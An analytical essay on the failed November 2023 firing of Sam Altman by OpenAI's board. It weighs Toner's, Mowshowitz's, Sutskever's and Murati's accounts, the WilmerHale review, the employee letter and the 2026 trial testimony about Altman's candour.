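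Mowshowitz responded to the summary with "let's see the report, then". The LessWrong evaluator presumed that the directors who joined in March 2024 had read the report, and counted their support for Altman in his favour, but there may have been no written report for them to read. In an article on the New Yorker investigation, Techzine states that no written report was released, and that six people involved in the inquiry thought it seemed designed to limit transparency. An unpublished document could still exist, but OpenAI's summary mentions only that WilmerHale "briefed" the special committee of Taylor and Summers several times. If there were only briefings, everyone else has had to depend on how the two men understood them.

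Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. He said he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

### The exchange in The Economist

Toner and McCauley complained in their Economist article that OpenAI had "relayed few specifics" to justify the review's conclusion, and had kept the report from employees, the press and the public. The LessWrong evaluator found this ironic, because critics had said much the same about the old board's announcement.

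Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, and a reader posted the key passages beneath Mowshowitz's essay. "We do not accept the claims made by Ms Toner and Ms McCauley," they wrote. This went further than the statement Mowshowitz had analysed, and it makes his phrase "awfully close to a corroboration" hard to defend as a description of the new board's position. Of Toner's examples, they addressed only ChatGPT, and they gave much the same defence as Altman. That defence explains why Altman might not have told the board about the launch, but it is not a denial that he failed to.

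They also overstated the review's findings. They wrote that it had "rejected the idea" that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman, and supported this by quoting its finding that the old board's decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. But that finding is about the directors' motives, not whether there were safety concerns that should have led them to act.

Taylor and Summers added that in six months of almost daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" and consistently collegial with his management team. Several LessWrong commenters disliked this statement. One thought Altman had already been caught lying to the public about the non-disparagement agreements. Another objected that the dispute was over what Altman had told the old board, and that he would naturally seem open with new directors at first. This commenter would have been more impressed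 if Taylor and Summers had vouched for Altman's character or said they were still watching him closely. He worried that they saw their job as checking whether Altman passed reviews rather than forming their own opinion of him.

The new directors' experience deserves some weight. If Altman misleads people as habitually as Farrow's sources say, Taylor and Summers had a fair chance to notice during six months of daily contact. But they were also defending their own decision to keep him, and Altman knew they had just investigated him for dishonesty.

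### Y Combinator and Loopt

Toner told the interviewer that problems with Altman began before OpenAI. She said that his previous employer, Y Combinator, had fired him and hushed it up, and that managers at Loopt, his first company, had twice asked its board to fire him.

The claim about Y Combinator probably came from a November 2023 Washington Post article, which cited three anonymous sources. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, denied it after the interview. He said that Altman had been running both Y Combinator and OpenAI for several years. When OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary with Altman as its chief executive, Jessica Livingston, Graham's wife and co-founder, told Altman that if he was going to work full-time on OpenAI, they should find someone else to run Y Combinator. Altman agreed. "We didn't want him to leave, just to choose one or the other," Graham wrote.

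Mowshowitz mostly believed Graham but didn't think this made Toner wrong. Altman had given up one of two incompatible jobs only when someone with the power to fire him told him to, so perhaps he was "effectively fired". Mowshowitz cited a response from GPT-4o, which he called the friendliest judge, that "fired" could be a reasonable word if Altman knew he would otherwise lose the job. He preferred "forced to choose" or "effectively fired" as more precise, then added, "Yes, that is a double standard on precision, no I don't care." The double standard weakens the post, because he went on to hold Taylor to his exact words.

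The LessWrong evaluator called Toner's claim that Altman was fired from Y Combinator false and considered it a big mistake. Graham had told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that "it would be wrong to use the word 'fired'", and a simple search would have turned this up. Some commenters disagreed. One argued that agreeing to be fired is still being fired, and another noticed that Graham kept writing that Altman "agreed", never that he "chose". They also said Altman had tried to stay on as Y Combinator's chairman, which suggests that he did not want a clean break.

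If Graham is telling the truth, "fired" is the wrong word. Altman could have kept his job at Y Combinator by giving up the one at OpenAI, and employers don't usually offer that choice to someone they are firing. The Post's sources may know something Graham left out, but Toner presented a disputed claim as settled.

The deposition transcript later showed that the same story had reached the directors before they fired Altman. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "similar behaviors", including creating chaos and pitting people against each other. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. This third-hand claim that Altman had already lost a job for the same faults may have made the directors' own suspicions seem better founded than they were.

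The Loopt story rests on anonymous sources in The Wall Street Journal, who said senior employees had complained of "deceptive and chaotic behavior". Loopt's board kept Altman until the company was sold in 2012. The LessWrong evaluator gave the story little weight because it surfaced more than ten years later and people at start-ups often fall out. He also thought Toner had told it too confidently, although she said "apparently". The complaint resembles the later ones but adds little to them because it lacks names and details.

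### Altman's answer, in 2024 and under oath

Mowshowitz wrote on 30 May 2024 that only Graham's statement had contradicted Toner's claims so far. He had overlooked Altman, who said in an interview the day before that he disagreed with her recollection of events. Altman did not say which parts he disputed.

Altman had to say more when Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examined him at the trial in May 2026. Molo first asked, "Are you completely trustworthy?" and Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Molo then listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to them or misled them. Altman said he was not aware of their testimony but disagreed with it, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from the courtroom. He would not concede that the old board had fired him for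 lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust. His lawyers later accused Molo of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", according to Tech Brew.

Of the four witnesses, Murati was the most useful, because she described her own dealings with Altman and had publicly defended her working relationship with him in 2024. Khaleej Times reports that her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said he was at times deceptive with her and others. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written the memo, but much of the evidence in it was not his own. Toner and McCauley repeated under oath what they had already said or told the board.

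Altman's explanation could account for some of this. Farrow, who interviewed him many times, thought he was less Machiavellian than his harshest critics believe, and reported that Altman spoke of being a people pleaser. A people pleaser might tell two colleagues what each wanted to hear without planning to deceive them. But miscommunication is a weaker excuse once people have pointed out the problem. Murati said in 2024 that Altman already knew all the feedback she had given the directors. If that feedback included her complaint that he contradicted himself, he had been warned before the board fired him.

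## If the board had cause, why did the firing fail?

Altman's dismissal lasted only five days. Toner attributed the reversal to fear, first among the directors and then among the staff. She said all four directors knew that if Altman suspected their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to prevent a vote. So they told "essentially almost no one" except their lawyers. Even Murati, whom they had picked as interim chief executive, found out only the evening before, according to *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*.

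Toner said that after the announcement, people at OpenAI heard that either Altman would come back at once, with no accountability and a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. Many had reasons to go along with this. Some were about to make a lot of money from a tender offer, and others loved their team or didn't want to lose their job. People who had seen Altman retaliate against critics, she said, feared what he would do to them if he stayed in power.

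Toner objected that these were never the only options, and that the eventual outcome was neither of them. She is partly right, since Altman returned without a board seat, regaining it only in March 2024, and D'Angelo kept his. But Taylor, the new chair, was one of two people the staff had suggested as directors. In the deposition excerpts Heath published, McCauley said Altman had proposed Taylor for the board before the firing. She also recalled that Taylor might have raised as a concern that he had known Altman for a long time.

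### Weeks of talk and no plan

Mowshowitz wrote that the directors went in with "basically no explanation, no plan, and got killed". He could see why they kept quiet, but not why that stopped them from preparing. They had talked for weeks without a leak, so they had time to write a clear statement with their lawyers. Several executives were complaining to them, and they could have asked those executives to go on the record. They also had to expect that Altman would fight back once he was out, or at least try to recruit OpenAI's staff for his next venture.

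He also thought the board had timed the firing badly, because the coming tender offer gave employees a direct financial reason to want the company back as it was. While Microsoft was discussing hiring Altman and most of the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated in a text message that Heath quotes that paying employees for their equity would cost at least $25 billion. That is an average of about $32 million each if all of it belonged to the roughly 770 people then on the staff.

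The directors had a reason not to wait for the sale to finish, although Mowshowitz doesn't discuss it. Altman was already trying to get Toner off the board, and without her vote the directors might have lost their majority. That could excuse the timing of the firing, but not the lack of a statement.

Getting signed accounts from the executives would have been harder than Mowshowitz suggests. To ask Murati for one, the directors would have had to trust her to keep their plan secret. Sutskever already knew about the plan, but he was nervous too. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he sent his memo on Altman by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". But Sutskever was going to vote for the firing, so the directors could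 have asked him for a version of the memo they could publish.

### What the employee letter can show

More than 700 employees signed the letter to the board, which said they might resign and join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them it had jobs there for everyone. They said they would leave "imminently" unless all the directors resigned, new independent directors "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd" took over, and Altman and Brockman got their positions back.

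Mowshowitz called this "a Basilisk situation", after a thought experiment well known on LessWrong in which a future superintelligence punishes everyone who could have helped create it but didn't. He asked how an employee looking at the letter would "dare not sign". She knows everyone will see who signed and who didn't. Sutskever has signed, so she presumes Altman will probably return. Even if he doesn't, he will still have money, power and a long memory, and OpenAI may well fall apart.

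On this account, signing is the safer choice for an employee whatever she thinks of Altman. Not signing could mark her as disloyal if he returns, and the directors can hardly punish nearly the whole company for signing if he doesn't. Each new name also makes his return look more likely, which adds to the pressure on people still hesitating. The first signatures are therefore better evidence of what people really thought than the last few hundred. Field reports that Murati signed first, which a doubtful employee could have taken as an even stronger hint than Sutskever's signature.

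Toner later described the same mechanism in Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board (with Helen Toner)* (2025). She called it a collective action problem in which each person had an interest in staying quiet, so criticism of a powerful man went unheard. She thought she could speak more openly than others because her career did not depend entirely on Silicon Valley.

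But people also sign letters because they agree with them. Many employees posted hearts for Altman online, or the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people". They had watched the board remove the head of a successful company without giving them an example of what he had done wrong. The LessWrong evaluator thought Toner's account of their motives was surely partly true, but didn't show that the letter was little or no evidence about the merits of the firing. He also noted that the company faced a choice between Altman and destruction mainly because so many employees were threatening to quit. He thought Altman could resist an unexplained firing by legitimate means, and that people tend to call persuasion "manipulation" when their opponents do it.

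Altman was certainly involved. In 78 text messages that he and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning, he asked her whether it was time to send the directors the letter, and she answered that it "wouldn't matter". In the same exchange he offered to "just walk away if that helps". We can't tell from either message what the signatories believed.

The signatories of the letter accused the board of incompetence and bad faith, and complained that it had never provided written evidence despite "many requests for specific facts". They praised the company's work but wrote nothing about whether Altman had been honest with his directors, which most of them could not have known. The letter is therefore good evidence that the board had lost the staff's support, but not that Altman had been candid. When Taylor cited the 95% of staff who signed in his reply to Toner, he was defending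 the decision to reinstate Altman, not rebutting her account of why the board had fired him.

### The explanation that never came

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, took a position between the two camps. Mowshowitz reported that Achiam thought the directors meant well and did not deserve to be "hated or ostracized", but had "massively screwed up". In Achiam's view, Altman's faults were not serious enough to justify firing him, although this was not obvious and the decision was not so unreasonable. But he thought that if the directors were going to fire Altman, they owed a clear and convincing explanation to everyone with a stake in OpenAI, not only to its employees.

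Mowshowitz disagreed about whether Altman deserved to be fired, but agreed about the explanation. He wrote that "you do not come at the king" if the attempt is going to fail, whatever the king has done. He could not work out why the directors had offered so little explanation, even privately to other executives, and concluded that "part of that answer is still hidden".

Toner has since given only a partial answer. On Clearer Thinking she called the reasons "a long, complicated, and really not that interesting story". In *Helen Toner*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, she said that former directors, unlike former employees, still have a duty of confidentiality, that her statements could come up in legal proceedings, and that people had told her things in confidence. She denied that there was some darker secret.

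These were her reasons for holding back in 2025, but at least the first one already applied in November 2023. She gave an example of the harm her silence did. Reuters had reported that a letter about a breakthrough called Q* contributed to the firing. Toner said the story was "totally false", but she had not commented on it earlier because the underlying research was confidential. She said the public had decided within hours that frightened directors were trying to hold back progress. Confidentiality might explain why the board could not publish its documents, but it is harder to see why it would have kept the board from saying, in one sentence, that Altman had misreported a safety approval.

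Sutskever's deposition suggests a simpler reason, which is that the directors did not expect a revolt. The Wall Street Journal had reported that he thought the employees would cheer. He denied this, but said he "had not expected them to feel strongly either way". According to OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review, the old board likewise did not anticipate that the firing would destabilise the company. Toner was sure that Altman would fight, but she described a fight to prevent the vote. The directors seem to have prepared carefully for the days before the firing but hardly at all for its aftermath.

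When OpenAI's lawyer asked for his assessment of the process, Sutskever said it was "rushed" because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but he said "planning" was the wrong word for most of that time because a vote was not yet feasible. He had apparently thought much less about how to remove Altman than about whether to do it.

The directors then made things worse in a meeting with the executives. The executives said that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying bluntly that it would be consistent. Her answer is defensible, because the board's first duty was to the mission, but the employees quoted it against her in their letter. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but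 his answer at the time was "definitely" no. He withdrew his support for the firing because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed.

### Murati and the wind

Murati's decision to side with Altman did more damage than Sutskever's, because the directors had chosen her to run the company. She told them she would not serve as interim chief executive unless they could "legitimize" the firing. Toner said Murati had waited to see how events would turn out. According to Field, Toner testified that Murati did not seem to grasp that she had "a pivotal role to play in legitimizing this decision herself". Toner called her "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her own complaints had been a significant factor in the firing.

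Murati, by contrast, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Field and Lopatto reported. Khaleej Times reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the directors for a fuller justification. At a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, she said that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

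Her position is coherent, since someone can have serious complaints about a chief executive and still prefer him to a collapse. But she knew more about the board's reasons than the letter she signed implies. In the early hours of Monday she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. Many of those reasons had come from her. She also helped create the danger she described. The company was at risk because its staff were threatening to leave, and she was the first to sign the threat. The directors needed her support to make the firing credible, but she would not give it until the firing was already credible.

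### The talks with Anthropic

Without Murati, the directors had no successor ready. Palazzolo reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* that they approached at least four executives about the job, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and suggested to him that the two companies merge. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, took the job on an interim basis.

In his deposition, Sutskever said the call with Anthropic took place on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing. He did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He remembered that Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles. He also recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that, of the directors, Toner seemed the most supportive of it. The talks ended almost immediately.

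Toner responded that "This part is false", in a post that Marketing AI Institute quotes. She said she had not arranged the call, and she disputed Sutskever's memory of the other directors' views, but she did not deny that the call took place. At the trial she said that a merger with Amodei in charge was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Lopatto (2026). She sounds less enthusiastic there than in Sutskever's version, but not opposed. Mowshowitz found her correction highly credible and considered the episode unrelated to everything else. It probably had nothing to do with the reasons for the firing, since no one has produced evidence of earlier merger talks. But the board would not have been discussing a merger with its main rival that weekend if it had arranged a succession.

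### Would openness have worked?

In November 2025, after Sutskever's deposition became public, Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board: Ilya's Testimony* that the dispute had mostly been about lying and management, "ordinary business issues" rather than AI safety. He wrote that Altman's side had diverted attention by blaming effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. OpenAI's lawyer was still pursuing such connections in the deposition, asking Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, and its ties to Anthropic.

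His description fits Murati, who testified that her concerns were "completely management related", but it fits the directors less well. McCauley agreed under questioning that six matters had contributed to the firing or made the directors' concerns worse, and four of them involved safety oversight. Three were the disputed reports and omissions about safety reviews. The fourth was a deadlock over adding an AI safety expert to the board, for which Toner partly blamed Altman, who generally preferred candidates with a commercial background. The directors don't seem to have fired him to slow OpenAI down, but much of their distrust of him was about safety.

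In the follow-up, Achiam also defends Altman. By then he was OpenAI's head of mission alignment and had recently criticised the company's legal tactics. He believed history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". According to Field and Lopatto, Achiam owns millions of dollars' worth of OpenAI shares and has sold more than $10 million worth, which is a reason for some caution about his view. Mowshowitz rejected Achiam's description but thought Altman was better than a generic replacement would be.

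Mowshowitz blamed the failure on the board's silence and, above all, on Murati's refusal to back the directors, which he called "fatal". He wrote that if the people behind the firing had been forthcoming from the start and otherwise executed well, "it would have worked, and Mira Murati ...".

Some evidence supports this. The employees complained that they had seen no evidence, and Murati asked for a better justification. The directors had concrete incidents to describe, and on that Friday nobody had yet offered a competing explanation. Mowshowitz can also explain why the details that came out later did not force Altman out. By then Altman had won, and it would take "a ten times worse set of behaviors" to put him in the same trouble again.

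But Murati is also the main evidence against it. She knew more about the complaints than almost anyone, the directors had gone through their reasons with her, and she still worked to bring Altman back. Employees who knew less and had millions of dollars at stake might have been no easier to persuade. The incidents were also easy to excuse one at a time, and some of the memo's claims would not have held up once the people named in it questioned them. Toner said on Clearer Thinking that a decision needs to be more obviously justified when more people have to accept it.

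Mowshowitz's explanation of the letter is also hard to reconcile with his confidence in openness. If employees signed mainly because they feared Altman and expected him to win, a list of his misdeeds would have given them little reason not to sign. It would have helped much more if they were sincerely angry at being left in the dark, a reading he plays down. There were probably employees of both kinds, and a proper explanation would have won over some of the angry ones. To persuade the fearful ones, the directors had to make it look likely that Altman would stay out, and for that they needed Murati to tell the staff on the Friday that she supported the decision and was staying.
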